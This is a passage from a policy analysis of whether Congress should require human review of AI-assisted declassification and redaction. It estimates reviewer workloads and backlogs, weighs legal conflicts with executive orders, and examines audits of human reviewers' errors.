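Abigail Kunkler of EPIC said that agencies tend to redact too much when they answer Freedom of Information Act requests, and that "AI trained on existing responses will reflect that." An expert at the University of Florida worried that AI would become "a very powerful tool for secrecy", according to Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*. The same reasoning applies to declassification, since the State Department trained its model on its reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. The usual conclusion is that a person should check what the software proposes to withhold.

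Kunkler herself didn't draw that conclusion. She said that AI "simply cannot make" the decisions the Act requires, and she doubted that depleted offices could check its work carefully. Taken literally, her comments are a case against using the software for redaction at all, even with a human reviewer.

Another problem with human review is that the reviewers may be the people whose decisions trained the software. If they were too cautious in 2021, they will probably approve the same caution in the software's decisions now. Charlston is more hopeful. He reported that the software had drawn attention to human "inconsistencies and errors".

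Other remedies don't depend on individual reviewers. The Air Force's Battering Ram project turns classification guides into machine-readable rules and detects contradictions between the guides and policy. Software that follows such rules would avoid copying reviewers' habits but would still reproduce any excessive secrecy in the guides. Congress could also loosen the secrecy rules themselves. A 2024 bill from Senators John Cornyn and Gary Peters would have created a task force to narrow the criteria for classifying records and cut the exemptions from automatic declassification, as Defense One (2024) reported.

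An agency could test the argument by giving withheld records to reviewers from a different agency who can't see the software's label. If those reviewers would release many of the records, a human check before withholding is worth having. The choice of agency would matter because, as Harper noted, the CIA often overrules the State Department's decisions to declassify.

### Reading everything means secrecy by delay

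Charlston wrote that agencies can't keep up with the growth in digital records just by adding staff. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board estimated that one intelligence agency might need two million reviewers. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said that AI could scan sensitive documents ahead of possible declassification, according to the Associated Press article *Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work*. None of them was discussing a review mandate, but their statements suggest an objection to one. If a law forbids release until a person has examined each record, and staff can't keep up, the unexamined records stay secret.

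An unfunded mandate could also slow work that agencies already do. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) made this criticism of a different proposal, a bill from Senators Jerry Moran and Jon Tester to require the declassification of certain records. The bill provided no new funds, so agencies would presumably have taken the money from their existing declassification programs.

The objection is persuasive against a duty to read every record, but much weaker against a duty to read a sample or only the proposed withholdings. If a mandate left the 25-year rule in place, records in the backlog would lose their classification without being read. The backlog would prolong secrecy only if the mandate suspended that deadline, as section 1041(c) did for Defense Department records. Even then, Congress could limit the delay. According to ExecutiveGov, one reform bill proposed a "drop-dead date"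 of 50 years, after which a document's classification would expire.

How serious the delay would be depends on how many records the mandate covers and how many a reviewer can examine in a year.

### People make mistakes too

Requiring human approval might worsen the results of good software if reviewers miss secrets and withhold harmless records. The best evidence for this objection comes from the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Responses to Questions from Acting Chairman Marco Rubio*, written after a 2020 Senate hearing. It describes a pilot at the University of Texas at Austin that used records from a Reagan-era electronic system. The software made fewer errors than several staff members with expertise in the period, and it was better at finding information that was still sensitive. The Board also learned that at least five people checked each record at one agency, and it expected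 automation to produce "far fewer errors".

The Board left a role for people, suggesting that software could separate the less sensitive records from those that needed "a closer (human) review". It gave no error counts for the Texas pilot and didn't explain who had decided which answers were correct, so the result is hard to assess.

Congress would be choosing between software alone and software with human review, so a mandate should be judged by comparing those two, not by comparing people with software. Suppose that a program misses 10 of 100 secret records and that reviewers miss 20 percent of the secrets they read. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewers will catch eight of the 10, and two will be released. If reviewers tend to miss the same records as the program, all 10 could be released. Reviewers might also overturn some of the program's correct proposals, which would count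 against requiring review.

A human check can be useful even if people are less accurate than the program, provided that they make different mistakes. They probably would if the program were deliberately attacked. The New York panelists worried that adversaries could hack a declassification program. If that happened, someone reading its output might notice that it had begun to release obvious secrets.

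### A check can become a signature

Green objects more broadly that people often can't do the oversight that policies assign to them. A busy reviewer accepts the software's proposal, so the rule adds a signature without changing the decision. He argued that the rule can even do harm by creating a false sense of security about software that nobody has tested properly. He made a similar point about Google's spam protection, noting that the people who oversee it have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

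Customs and Border Protection plans to have Google's AI tools recommend redactions for roughly 100,000 to 140,000 information requests, and employees will review the results. The agency expects this to cut processing times significantly. But more than 600 of the government's information specialists have left since Trump's second term began, including nearly 100 from the Department of Homeland Security. Careful checking by the remaining staff will reduce the time the software saves.

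Green prefers institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, show evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and submit that case to public review. Green is not arguing against regulation, and a statute could require these steps.

Green objects to weak checks, so his argument applies to the State Department's and Homeland Security's policies as much as to an act of Congress. Declassification reviewers may also do better than many of the officials he had in mind, because looking for secrets was already their job. An agency could test them by slipping known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

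### A statute outlasts the technology

Software can improve faster than Congress amends laws, so a mandate based on what programs can't do today might force people to repeat work that programs later do well. The Kyl amendment's page-by-page rule, which Congress wrote for paper files, is a precedent. The Board has called the Obama administration's order "wholly outdated", and a president can replace an order much more easily than Congress can replace a statute.

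The technology also works better on some kinds of records than on others. Eric Stein, who oversaw the State Department's program, said that it "starts to struggle a little bit" with photographs, videos and other less uniform records, according to Federal News Network. A single rule for all records could require more human review than cables need and less than video needs.

Congress can reduce this problem with an expiry date, or with an exemption for software that passes a specified test. Either would work only if someone regularly measures the software's performance. Both suit a mandate that exists because programs make too many errors, since that duty should end when the programs improve. But if the mandate exists because an official has to answer for the decision, even a perfect program wouldn't remove the need for review. Supporters who give both reasons will have to decide which one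 the expiry clause should follow.

### Whether the agency or Congress should set the rule

Agencies already set controls without a statute. State built human checks into its program, and Homeland Security says that employees will review the AI's proposed redactions. The Pentagon is also setting its own controls for the Automated Classification Management Environment, the tools in the trial it ordered in October 2026. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg's memorandum puts the under secretary for intelligence and security in charge of the work and of issuing supporting policies, according to ExecutiveGov. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the department was rolling the system out by late November. If agencies know their records best and can adjust their controls as the software changes, a statute may be unnecessary.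 Officials at these agencies haven't made that argument against legislation, but their programs are the best evidence for it.

Harper, by contrast, argued that presidents have set nearly all secrecy rules by executive order, and that this has led to too many secrets and too little oversight. Her argument is about secrecy rules in general, but it also supports requiring human review if agencies can quietly drop their own checks.

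There is some evidence that human checks might weaken. Charlston wrote that the State Department was willing "to surrender some direct human oversight" in its cable program. The Department of Homeland Security classed its planned redaction tool as not "high-impact", which exempts it from some of the usual risk controls. Checks can also weaken without a policy change, because the people who did them have left.

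A statute doesn't guarantee that agencies will comply either. Congress required the Pentagon to produce a backlog plan by early 2020, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, but the plan became public only in October 2021. A president might also dispute Congress's power to control declassification. The most useful evidence would be a record, over several years, of what share of the software's proposals people at the State Department and other agencies have examined. If that share has held steady through staff cuts and changes of administration, the case for a statute is weaker.

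### A check before release or a check before withholding

Human review can mean checking records before they are released, to protect secrets, or before they are withheld, to protect public access. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these as one safeguard. The State Department's cables from 1998 show how different the two requirements would be.

| | Check before release | Check before withholding |
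|---|---|---|
| Error that it can prevent | Wrongful release | Wrongful withholding |
| Main argument for it | A release cannot be undone | Software repeats past secrecy |
| 1998 cables that a person would have to read | 72,891 | 1,427 |
| If reviewers fall behind | Cables stay secret, if the law suspends the deadline | Cables lose their classification at 25 years, unless the law says otherwise |

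Checking cables before release would take about 51 times as much reading as checking decisions to withhold them. This comparison excludes the cables that the model couldn't classify, which people have to read in either case. The State Department's program is already closer to the second kind of check, because its reviewers validate every decision to withhold.

Human reviewers who check only the records that the software marks for release can correct it only by withholding more, while a check of the records it withholds can only add to what is released. Requiring just one of these checks therefore changes the balance between secrecy and access, even if every reviewer is careful and fair. A senator worried about foreign intelligence services and a historian worried about closed archives could both support "human review" but disagree about which check the law should require.

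The last row of the table presents a risk for supporters of access. If a law requires a person to approve every withholding but provides too few reviewers, a cable that the software correctly flagged could be declassified by default because no one read it before the 25-year deadline. A shortage of reviewers could have the opposite effect on requested records, which generally stay closed until the agency acts.

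Congress has considered a narrower requirement for human review. A Senate committee approved S. 1865, a general bill on government AI, which would give people an appeal with human review when an AI-generated decision may harm them, according to FEDweek's *Senate Committee Passes Bills on AI Disclosure; Security of Leased Space*. This approach limits the work to disputed cases and could help a researcher whose request for a cable has failed. It would do little for cables withheld in the automatic program, since researchers can't easily appeal a decision about a record they don't know exists.

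## Estimating review time and meeting deadlines set by executive order

How much a human review mandate would delay declassification depends on how long the reading takes and on what happens to records that nobody has read by the deadline. A simple formula gives the reading time:

reviewer-years = (pages × readings per page) ÷ (pages per hour × hours per year)

The Air Force mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages in an August 2026 notice asking companies for ideas on managing classified information, according to ExecutiveGov. If a reviewer reads 60 pages an hour for 1,500 hours a year, which leaves time for leave, training and meetings, they get through 90,000 pages a year. Reading the backlog once would take about 1,560 reviewers one year and, at $50 an hour, cost about $117 million.

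ExecutiveGov's article doesn't make clear whether the 140 million pages belong to the whole Pentagon or only to the Air Force. It also doesn't give the share that are permanent records, the only ones the 25-year program covers.

### How fast people review

Agencies don't seem to publish how many pages a declassification reviewer reads in an hour. The closest figure is an estimate in a 2012 report by the Public Interest Declassification Board that one full-time employee can review ten four-drawer filing cabinets of text in a year. That is 100,000 pages a year, or 67 an hour, if a cabinet holds 10,000 pages, and 100 an hour if it holds 15,000.

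The Energy Department's spending on its search of released files implies a much faster pace of about 450 pages an hour, but its staff were looking only for nuclear information and may not have read every page.

| Pages per hour | Basis | Reviewer-years to read 140 million pages once | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Illustrative, for dense or difficult pages | 3,110 | 6,220 |
| 60 | Illustrative | 1,560 | 3,110 |
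| 67 | The Board's ten cabinets a year, at 10,000 pages each | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| 450 | Energy Department costs, at $50 an hour | 210 | 415 |

The highest estimate for a single reading is about 15 times the lowest, so a cost estimate for a mandate is no more reliable than its assumption about reading speed. Congress could ask agencies to time their reviewers on a sample of real files before accepting any of these figures.

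The estimate depends just as much on the number of readings. If a record contains information from three agencies, at least three people have to look at it. The agency the Board described reads each record five times. At five readings per record, the 140 million pages would take about 7,800 reviewer-years. A mandate might add another reading or make an existing one compulsory, depending on how Congress words it.

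Software could reduce the number of pages that people read. If they read only a tenth of the backlog, one reading would take 156 reviewer-years. But someone would first have to scan all 140 million pages, and the formula doesn't include that work. The Pentagon's new tools may not help much with old paper. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the memo behind the trial attributes problems to outdated procedures for both classification and declassification, but the trial covers only decisions to classify new information.

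### From reviewer-years to calendar years

New records keep arriving while reviewers work through the old ones. The time needed to clear a backlog is therefore

years to clear = backlog ÷ (pages reviewed per year − new pages per year)

A team of 200 people who each read 90,000 pages a year can review 18 million pages annually. It would clear a backlog of 140 million pages in just under eight years if no new pages arrived. If 10 million new pages arrived each year, it would need 17.5 years, and if 18 million arrived each year, it would never finish.

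Referrals to other agencies add waiting time that estimates in reviewer-years don't include. The Board wrote in 2012 that agencies reviewed shared documents one after another, "with little pressure for timely action". A document can therefore wait months for a decision that takes ten minutes, and hiring more first readers would only lengthen the queue at the next agency.

Harper proposed two remedies in her Knight First Amendment Institute article. One is to make every agency spend a sum equal to 10 percent of its classification costs on declassification, which would pay for reviewers. The other is to let the National Archives declassify old records in its custody without sending them back to the agencies that wrote them. The second would probably help more where these referrals cause most of the delay.

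### Reading the State Department's cables

By this formula, reviewing diplomatic cables takes surprisingly little time. If a cable has two pages and a reviewer reads 60 pages an hour, reading all 72,891 cables from 1998 that State's model marked for release would take about 2,430 hours, or 1.6 reviewer-years. Reading the 1,427 marked for withholding would take about 48 hours.

The department expects 650,000 cables a year by 2030. Reading each one once would take about 14 reviewer-years under the same assumptions. Even at ten minutes a cable, the total would be 72 reviewer-years.

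These figures are hard to reconcile with Kootz's statement that there are too many cables for human review to be sustainable. He may have been assuming much slower reading, several readings per cable or a very small staff. Alternatively, referrals could be the main burden. But if the assumptions here are roughly right, Congress could pay for people to read every cable. It would then have to decide whether the secrets they caught were worth the money.

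### The estimate of two million reviewers

The Board's figure of two million reviewers for one intelligence agency points the other way. The calculation has three steps:

- the agency accumulates about one petabyte of classified records, which is a million gigabytes;
- one petabyte equals about 20 million four-drawer cabinets of text;
- one employee reviews ten cabinets a year, so 20 million cabinets need two million employees.

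The Board made a mistake in the first step. It wrote that the petabyte builds up every 18 months, but then calculated the staff needed to review a petabyte every year. At two thirds of a petabyte a year, the agency would need 1.3 million reviewers. If it had to review only its permanent records, it would need about 107,000, using David's figure of 8 percent.

The conversion to filing cabinets matters even more. It assumes 50 megabytes per cabinet, or about five kilobytes per page if the cabinet holds 10,000 pages. That is reasonable for plain text, but a scanned page can easily take 20 times as much space. The Board noted that a petabyte could also hold about 13.3 years of high-definition video, which one person could watch in 78 years at 1,500 hours a year. Reviewing a petabyte could therefore take 78 reviewer-years or two million, depending on its contents.

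The estimate therefore shows that people could not read a petabyte of text, but not that any agency has that much text. A drafter should ask agencies how many documents of each type they have, rather than how much storage the documents fill.

### When a statute conflicts with the order

The 25-year rule declassifies records even if nobody has read them, and a human review mandate could forbid that. If Congress had barred the State Department from declassifying a cable until a person had examined it, a 1998 cable that nobody had examined by December 31, 2023, would have stayed classified.

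When a statute conflicts with an executive order, the statute prevails as long as it is constitutional. The Kyl amendment already has this effect for files that may contain nuclear information. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 2012 that, because Congress had put the amendment's requirement into law, it "trumps" any order or goal a President might set.

If a mandate barred only the *release* of unread records, an unread cable would lose its classification at 25 years but stay closed. A researcher who requested it could argue that the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for classified information no longer applied. The Act also exempts records that other statutes keep closed, but a statute enacted since late 2009 qualifies only if it expressly cites that exemption. A mandate without the citation might not prevent someone from obtaining the cable through a lawsuit.

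A President might respond that the Constitution gives him control over national security secrets and that Congress can't restrict it. The usual authority for this claim is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had refused a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine facility, and then dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that a federal personnel board could not second-guess the refusal. It added that the President's authority to classify information and control access to it comes mainly from his role as commander in chief and doesn't depend on a grant from Congress.

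But *Egan* supports the claim less than it first appears to. The Court was interpreting a statute about personnel appeals, and it did not strike down any law. It also wrote that courts hesitate to intrude on military and national security decisions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress would do so by enacting a mandate.

Congress can cite its constitutional powers to make rules for the armed forces and to control spending. It has regulated nuclear secrets by statute since 1946. In a 1998 law on whistleblowers in the intelligence agencies, it declared that it shares responsibility for national security with the President. It has seldom gone further. Harper noted that a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan recommended a general law on secrecy nearly three decades ago, and that Congress largely ignored the recommendation.

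When a President defies a statute, the courts generally ask whether the Constitution gives him exclusive power over the matter. Presidents have occasionally won on that ground, as in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), where the Supreme Court struck down a passport law because it interfered with the President's exclusive power to recognize foreign governments. No Supreme Court decision has settled whether the power to declassify is also exclusive.

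A mandate would probably survive a legal challenge if it applied only to how agencies process old records. The Kyl amendment has regulated that processing since 1998, and administrations of both parties have followed it. A law that stopped a President from personally declassifying a document would be much more vulnerable.

The difference matters because Presidents also delegate this power. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reported that President Trump had claimed this freedom for Bill Pulte, one of his appointees. One former official warned that releases made without regard to the consequences could expose hacking tools, damage foreign relationships and get people killed. A mandate limited to the automatic program would not cover such releases, which might be the most dangerous.

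### The 2009 backlog

In December 2009, President Obama told the new National Declassification Center to finish processing about 400 million pages at the National Archives by the end of 2013. The Center counted 361 million. At 60 pages an hour, reading them all once would take 1,000 people about four years. But agencies had already reviewed many of the pages, so much of the Center's work was to establish what had been done with each file and what remained.

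By the end of 2012, the Center had fully processed almost 94 million pages and released 57 million of them, according to David. That was about 31 million pages a year. The Center would have had to work more than eight times as fast to finish the remaining 265 million or so in 2013. It said it would probably miss the deadline, mainly because of the page-by-page rule for nuclear information.

The Federation of American Scientists agreed that Congress was mainly to blame. It thought critics had been unfair to the Center, whose staff were improving procedures and releasing records faster. It saw little hope of a sensible process until Congress repealed the rule.

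David reported that about half of the remaining pages still needed the nuclear review, a decision by another agency, or both. A page that needed both would have stayed in the queue even without the Kyl amendment, so his figures don't show how much of the delay the amendment caused.

Repeal might also have changed less than the Federation hoped. David found that almost no agency had declassified records in bulk in the program's early years, even when the files were old and low-level. The Board wrote in 2012 that agencies designed their reviews "to accept no risk", which was more cautious than the order required. Reviewers who worked that way would probably have kept reading every page after repeal.

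The exception for records "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear information provided little relief. All the evidence David had seen indicated that agencies had certified very few file series under it. An official who certifies a series takes the blame if a secret turns up in it, but gains little if the files reach researchers a few years sooner. A human review mandate with a similar exception for low-risk records could have the same problem.

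### The 2025 assassination files

In 1992, long before the 2025 order, Congress required the government to release the Kennedy assassination records in full by October 2017, unless the President certified that the harm from release outweighed the public interest. Presidents Trump and Biden both used that exception to keep some of them closed.

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14176. It gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General 15 days to present a plan for releasing the remaining records on President Kennedy, and 45 days to review the records on Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. and present a plan for releasing them. Both deadlines applied to the plans, not the releases. The first large release of the Robert Kennedy files came in April 2025, and that of the King files in July.

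In March, Trump announced that the government would publish about 80,000 pages on President Kennedy the next day. Justice Department lawyers reviewed documents through the night, according to press reports. At 60 pages an hour, reading 80,000 pages once takes about 1,330 hours, which is less than one reviewer's working year. Finishing in a single eight-hour shift would take 167 people. The deadline was a bigger problem than the volume, because a small team could have read everything carefully in a few months.

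The published files contained the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, including former congressional staff. Many of the documents had been public for years with such details blacked out, until officials removed the redactions.

This was a failure to protect privacy rather than national security secrets. Social Security numbers aren't classified, so a reviewer looking only for intelligence sources could correctly clear a page full of them. The Board's 2012 report listed privacy as a separate check that records need before release. Requiring a person to check for classified information would not necessarily make anyone look for personal data.

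A mandate for human review might not have changed the outcome, because people did review documents before the release. A law that required only that a person examine each record would have allowed an exhausted lawyer to do it late at night. Simple software might have been better at finding Social Security numbers, because it can search legible scans for the nine-digit pattern without getting tired.

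In June 2025 Gabbard said that AI tools had allowed the government to go through the assassination files much faster than people reading every page. Her claim is plausible, but it addresses only speed. Judging the tools would also require knowing whether officials used them to search for personal data, what the tools missed and who checked their results.

### Records from 2001

Permanent records that agencies created in 2001 reach the 25-year deadline on December 31, 2026. They include documents about the September 11 attacks. Some of the most sensitive of these will probably stay classified past the deadline because of the exemptions and extensions that David described, although many people expect the files to be opened then.

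| Record created in 2001 | When it loses its classification automatically |
|---|---|
| Ordinary permanent record with no exemption | December 31, 2026 |
| Record that an agency overlooked by mistake | Up to three years later, at the end of 2029 |
| Film, video or microfilm | Up to five years later, at the end of 2031 |
| Part of a block of files that continues to 2004 | End of 2029, 25 years after the newest document |
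| Exempted information or file series | Normally no later than the end of 2051 |
| Information identifying a human source, or key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction | As late as the end of 2076, if exempted |
| Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data | Never under this program |

Information that belongs to another agency can also take longer to review. David put the limit at three years from the referral, and the one-year limit in the federal rules starts only when the National Archives notifies the other agency.

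The exemption for whole file series could be the most important of these. In 1998 the White House exempted 94.5 million CIA pages this way, about 60 percent of the agency's records in the program. Ten agencies had approved series exemptions in 2012, including the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. The public knows little about which files these exemptions cover, so an outsider can't work out how many records from 2001 will open.

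The deadline also doesn't apply directly to all September 11 records. The 9/11 Commission was part of the legislative branch, while the 25-year rule covers agency and presidential records. Even if the rule applied to the Commission's interviews, they would not lose their classification until the end of 2028 or 2029, because the Commission did its work in 2003 and 2004. At a public meeting in January 2026, Michael Thomas, head of the Information Security Oversight Office, said that different legal standards govern the executive, legislative and private records on the attacks. Ezra Cohen, one of the Board's vice chairs, warned that the release of these records was on course to be "just as delayed, if not more delayed" than that of the Kennedy files, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances.

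The most prominent releases so far came through a separate political decision. The Board had asked for two sets of Commission records: interviews with senior officials and a 7,000-word summary of the President's Daily Briefs, the intelligence reports prepared for the President each day. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026), a post on the Board's blog, explains that the Board chose the summary because requesting the briefs themselves would have required several agencies to review a large volume of very sensitive records.

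The Public Interest Declassification Board had appealed for the summary in 2022, and it wrote to Trump on June 30, 2026. The National Security Council then directed the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel to review the records. The Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) described the review as "line-by-line." The government published the summary and interviews with five former officials, including Condoleezza Rice and George Tenet, on September 11, the 25th anniversary of the attacks.

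The 7,000-word summary takes about half an hour to read, but it was released four years after the Board's appeal and less than 11 weeks after the letter to the President. Reading time explains almost none of that delay. The agencies had to agree on what was still sensitive, and they seem to have agreed faster once the White House wanted an answer.

The CIA published parts of 71 daily briefs on the same day, at its director's order. They included more than 100 pages that the public had never seen, according to NDTV Profit's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026). The release covered 2001 and the years before the September 11 attacks. Any briefs from 1998 to 2000 had already passed their 25-year deadlines, so an exemption had presumably kept them closed.

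More records remain secret. CBS News' *Blanche vows to release more 9/11 documents* reported that Attorney General Todd Blanche promised further releases in mid-September but gave no timetable. He said the government was withholding only genuinely classified information and was not doing so to protect Saudi Arabia or any other country. Victims' families disagree and planned to ask a federal appeals court on October 7 for documents that they say link Saudi Arabia to the attacks, according to ABC News' *9/11 families to seek release of documents* (2026).

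### What happens when time runs out

If reviewers haven't finished by the deadline, the government can declassify the unread records, keep them classified or extend the deadline. Suppose 10 million pages reach the deadline each year, reviewers can read 6 million, and one unread page in 10,000 is still sensitive.

| Default | What happens to the 4 million unread pages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 400 sensitive pages lose their protection, along with 3,999,600 harmless ones | The 25-year rule |
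| Continued secrecy | The 400 sensitive pages stay protected, and the 3,999,600 harmless ones stay closed | The Kyl amendment |
| Extension | All 4 million wait, and the same choice returns at the new deadline | The postponements of 1999 and 2003 |

When records are released by default at a deadline, the agency has to review them in time or risk losing control of them. The default also gives the agency a reason to claim broad exemptions in advance, because exempting a whole series takes less work than reading it. If review and exemptions are not enough, the agency can ask the President for more time.

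Records were supposed to be declassified by default when the deadline passed, but presidents repeatedly extended the deadline when agencies fell far enough behind. Clinton's 1995 order set the first deadline for April 2000. In 1999, with about 1.3 billion pages still to deal with, he moved it to October 2001 for records that concerned one agency and to April 2003 for records that concerned several. President George W. Bush moved the deadline to the end of 2006, and to the end of 2009 for records that concerned several agencies. Two days before the 2009 deadline, Obama signed an order that replaced it with a limit of three years from each referral.

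Declassification doesn't guarantee publication. When David wrote in 2013, the CIA and the National Security Agency could keep all their permanent records for 50 years before handing them to the National Archives. A CIA report from 2001 could be declassified in 2026 and not reach the Archives until 2051, unless the agency published it sooner or someone requested it.

If records stay secret by default, the agency can fall behind without losing control of any of them, and researchers have to wait. This default makes sense where a single mistake could do great harm, as with nuclear weapon designs. It is much harder to justify for ordinary cables, most of which contain nothing sensitive.

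An extension helps only if, before the new deadline, the agency adds reviewers, reads each page fewer times or gets software it can trust with some of the reading. In the example, another 4 million pages go unread every year, so without such a change the backlog would grow from 4 million pages to 16 million during a three-year extension.

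## Measuring how often human reviewers make mistakes

Studies of human error in declassification measure how often two reviewers disagree about the same record, or how often a higher authority reverses a reviewer's decision. Researchers use these measures because there is no set of correct answers to check decisions against. Whether a 1998 cable still needs protection, for example, depends on a prediction of the harm its release would do, and experienced officials can disagree about that.

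When two reviewers make opposite decisions about a record, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree about 20 percent of records, their error rates add up to at least 20 percent, so the average is at least 10 percent. The average could be much higher, because reviewers who agree may both be wrong. A reversal by a higher authority shows only that the authority would have decided differently. The authority can be wrong too, and it sees only the records that someone sends it.

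Two independent readings can also give a rough estimate of recall, with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose Ana flags 40 records in a pile, Ben flags 50, and 25 are on both lists. Ana found half of Ben's 50, so her recall is probably about 50 percent. Ben found 25 of Ana's 40, so his is about 63 percent. The pile would then contain about 80 sensitive records (40 × 50 ÷ 25), of which both reviewers missed about 15.

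The method assumes that the flagged records really are sensitive and that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If Ana and Ben tend to miss the same sensitive records, the method underestimates how often each of them misses one. The agency where at least five people check each record could make this estimate from its existing reviews, as long as the reviewers can't see one another's decisions.

### The 2006 audit of withdrawn records

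In late 2005 the historian Matthew Aid complained to the National Archives that records once open to researchers had disappeared from the shelves. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) investigated, and its *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that agencies and Archives staff had withdrawn at least 25,315 records during ten separate efforts to find mistaken releases in open files.

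The auditors examined 1,353 of the withdrawn records. They called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the information clearly met the standards for continued classification. They called it inappropriate if none of the information clearly did, or if the agency had broken the rules on reclassifying released records. They called the doubtful cases questionable.

| Who withdrew the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
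|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after finding documents online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All five | 22,053 | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

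The table contains evidence of both kinds of error. The 64 percent are mostly wrongful releases, because the records still contained secrets when they reached the open shelves. The 24 percent are wrongful withholdings by the people who searched for those mistakes.

Neither figure is an error rate for reviewers in general. The auditors counted all 134 FEMA records as inappropriate withdrawals, whether or not they contained real secrets, because the agency had no right to reclassify them at the time. The Air Force made about 80 percent of the withdrawals in the table, but its records made up only 30 percent of the sample. If each sample is typical of the effort it came from, weighting the samples by the number of records each effort withdrew lowers the share of clearly inappropriate withdrawals from 24 to about 12 percent and raises the questionable share to 17 percent.

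The CIA withdrew some records to obscure which ones mattered, not because it misjudged them. When it reviewed its initial selection from the State Department files, it proposed to keep less than 1 percent of the records entirely secret and to release 32 percent in full. It then withheld the whole selection, along with a similar number of unclassified records. Some of the Air Force's inappropriate withdrawals may have been correct at the time, because its guide later became more permissive.

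The auditors' test was also lenient toward agencies, because one secret name was enough to justify withdrawing a whole document. In the CIA's search prompted by documents online, about 45 percent of the withdrawals that passed the test did so only because a CIA official's name appeared on the distribution list. Nearly all of these involved one of two names, and the CIA had already declassified one of them elsewhere.

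The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treated the results as representative of classification throughout the government. The sample does not support so broad a conclusion. The people who withdrew the records were looking for secrets in files that others had opened, and they may well have been more suspicious than a reviewer doing routine work.

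The audit is more useful for explaining why reviewers released secrets. Most of the agencies' searches began, at least in part, because earlier reviewers had failed to recognize another agency's information. The Air Force's search concerned intelligence methods so closely held that reviewers from several agencies, including the Air Force, hadn't recognized them. A law requiring a person to read each record won't prevent this kind of mistake if nobody has told the reviewers what to look for.

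Unfamiliarity also led agencies to withhold records wrongly. The auditors found that agencies were more likely to wrongly withdraw a record when protecting another agency's information than when protecting their own. It therefore matters whether a human review mandate assigns the check to the agency that holds the record or the one that wrote the sensitive passage.

### Cases where reviewers disagreed

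The Kennedy Library's records went through several reviews. In July 2002 a team from the National Archives quickly went through almost 200,000 pages, after library staff found errors in reviews from the 1990s. The team flagged 405 documents that might have needed another agency's approval before release. By the time of the audit, the agencies concerned had decided on 399 of them:

- 319 needed no protection;
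- 62 contained some classified information;
- 18 were classified in full.

The earlier reviewers had therefore wrongly released at least 80 documents, or about one for every 2,500 pages the team checked. Only 20 percent of the documents the team flagged turned out to be sensitive. This precision was low partly because the team was choosing documents to refer, not ruling on whether they were secret. The team's recall is unknown because nobody rechecked the pages it didn't flag.

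Of the 816 records that the Kennedy Library withdrew in its various searches, agencies had already returned 423 to the public in whole or in part. That is hard to reconcile with the audit, which judged 98 percent of the library's sampled withdrawals appropriate. The auditors may have sampled mostly records that were still closed, or they may have applied a stricter standard than the agencies that owned the information. If the standards differed, the error rate for the library's reviewers would depend on which standard was used.

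An agency can also contradict itself. Among the 254 records from the CIA's search prompted by documents online, the auditors found 28 that the CIA had apparently already declassified in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. Neither the CIA nor the National Archives noticed the earlier declassification.

A better-known example is a 1975 Defense Intelligence Agency profile of Augusto Pinochet, the Chilean dictator. The government released the profile in full in 1999. When the National Security Archive obtained another copy in 2003, the agency had blacked out parts of it, including the information that Pinochet drank scotch and pisco sours.

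People remember cases like this because they are absurd, so these cases can't show how often reviewers disagree. To measure that, an agency would have several trained reviewers judge the same random sample of records without seeing one another's answers.

Researchers who study search engines have measured how often reviewers agree on whether a document is relevant, though not on whether it should be secret. In 2000 Ellen Voorhees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology compared the judgments of people who had assessed the same documents for relevance to a topic. The institute has often hired retired intelligence analysts for this work. Of the documents that at least one judge in a typical pair called relevant, only 42 to 49 percent were called relevant by both. Sensitivity could be easier to judge than relevance, because reviewers have written guides, or harder, because they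 have to predict harm.

### Scores for agency programs

After the audit, ISOO began to grade agencies' recent declassification work. According to the National Archives, its reviewers looked for three faults:

- missed equities, where the agency failed to notice another agency's information, which can lead to wrongful release;
- improper exemptions, where it kept a record secret without a valid ground, which is wrongful withholding;
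- improper referrals, where it sent a record to another agency unnecessarily, which causes delay.

The average score rose from 79 in fiscal 2008 to 97 in fiscal 2012, according to ISOO's *2012 Report to the President*. This suggests that agencies had corrected many of the faults behind the earlier withdrawals, though part of the rise may come from a change in which agencies ISOO assessed (22 in 2008 and 16 in 2012).

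A score of 97 doesn't mean that 97 percent of decisions were correct. Because a single grade covers all three faults, it can't show whether an agency reduced wrongful releases, wrongful withholdings or unnecessary referrals. More importantly, ISOO checked whether reviewers had applied their agency's guide properly, not whether the guide was too restrictive. An agency could score highly while withholding a great deal of harmless information, as long as its reviewers were following the guide.

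The scores show that regular outside inspection of human reviewers is practical. For the results to be useful in judging software, inspectors would have to report each kind of error separately, as a share of the decisions they checked.

### How often the appeals panel overrules agencies

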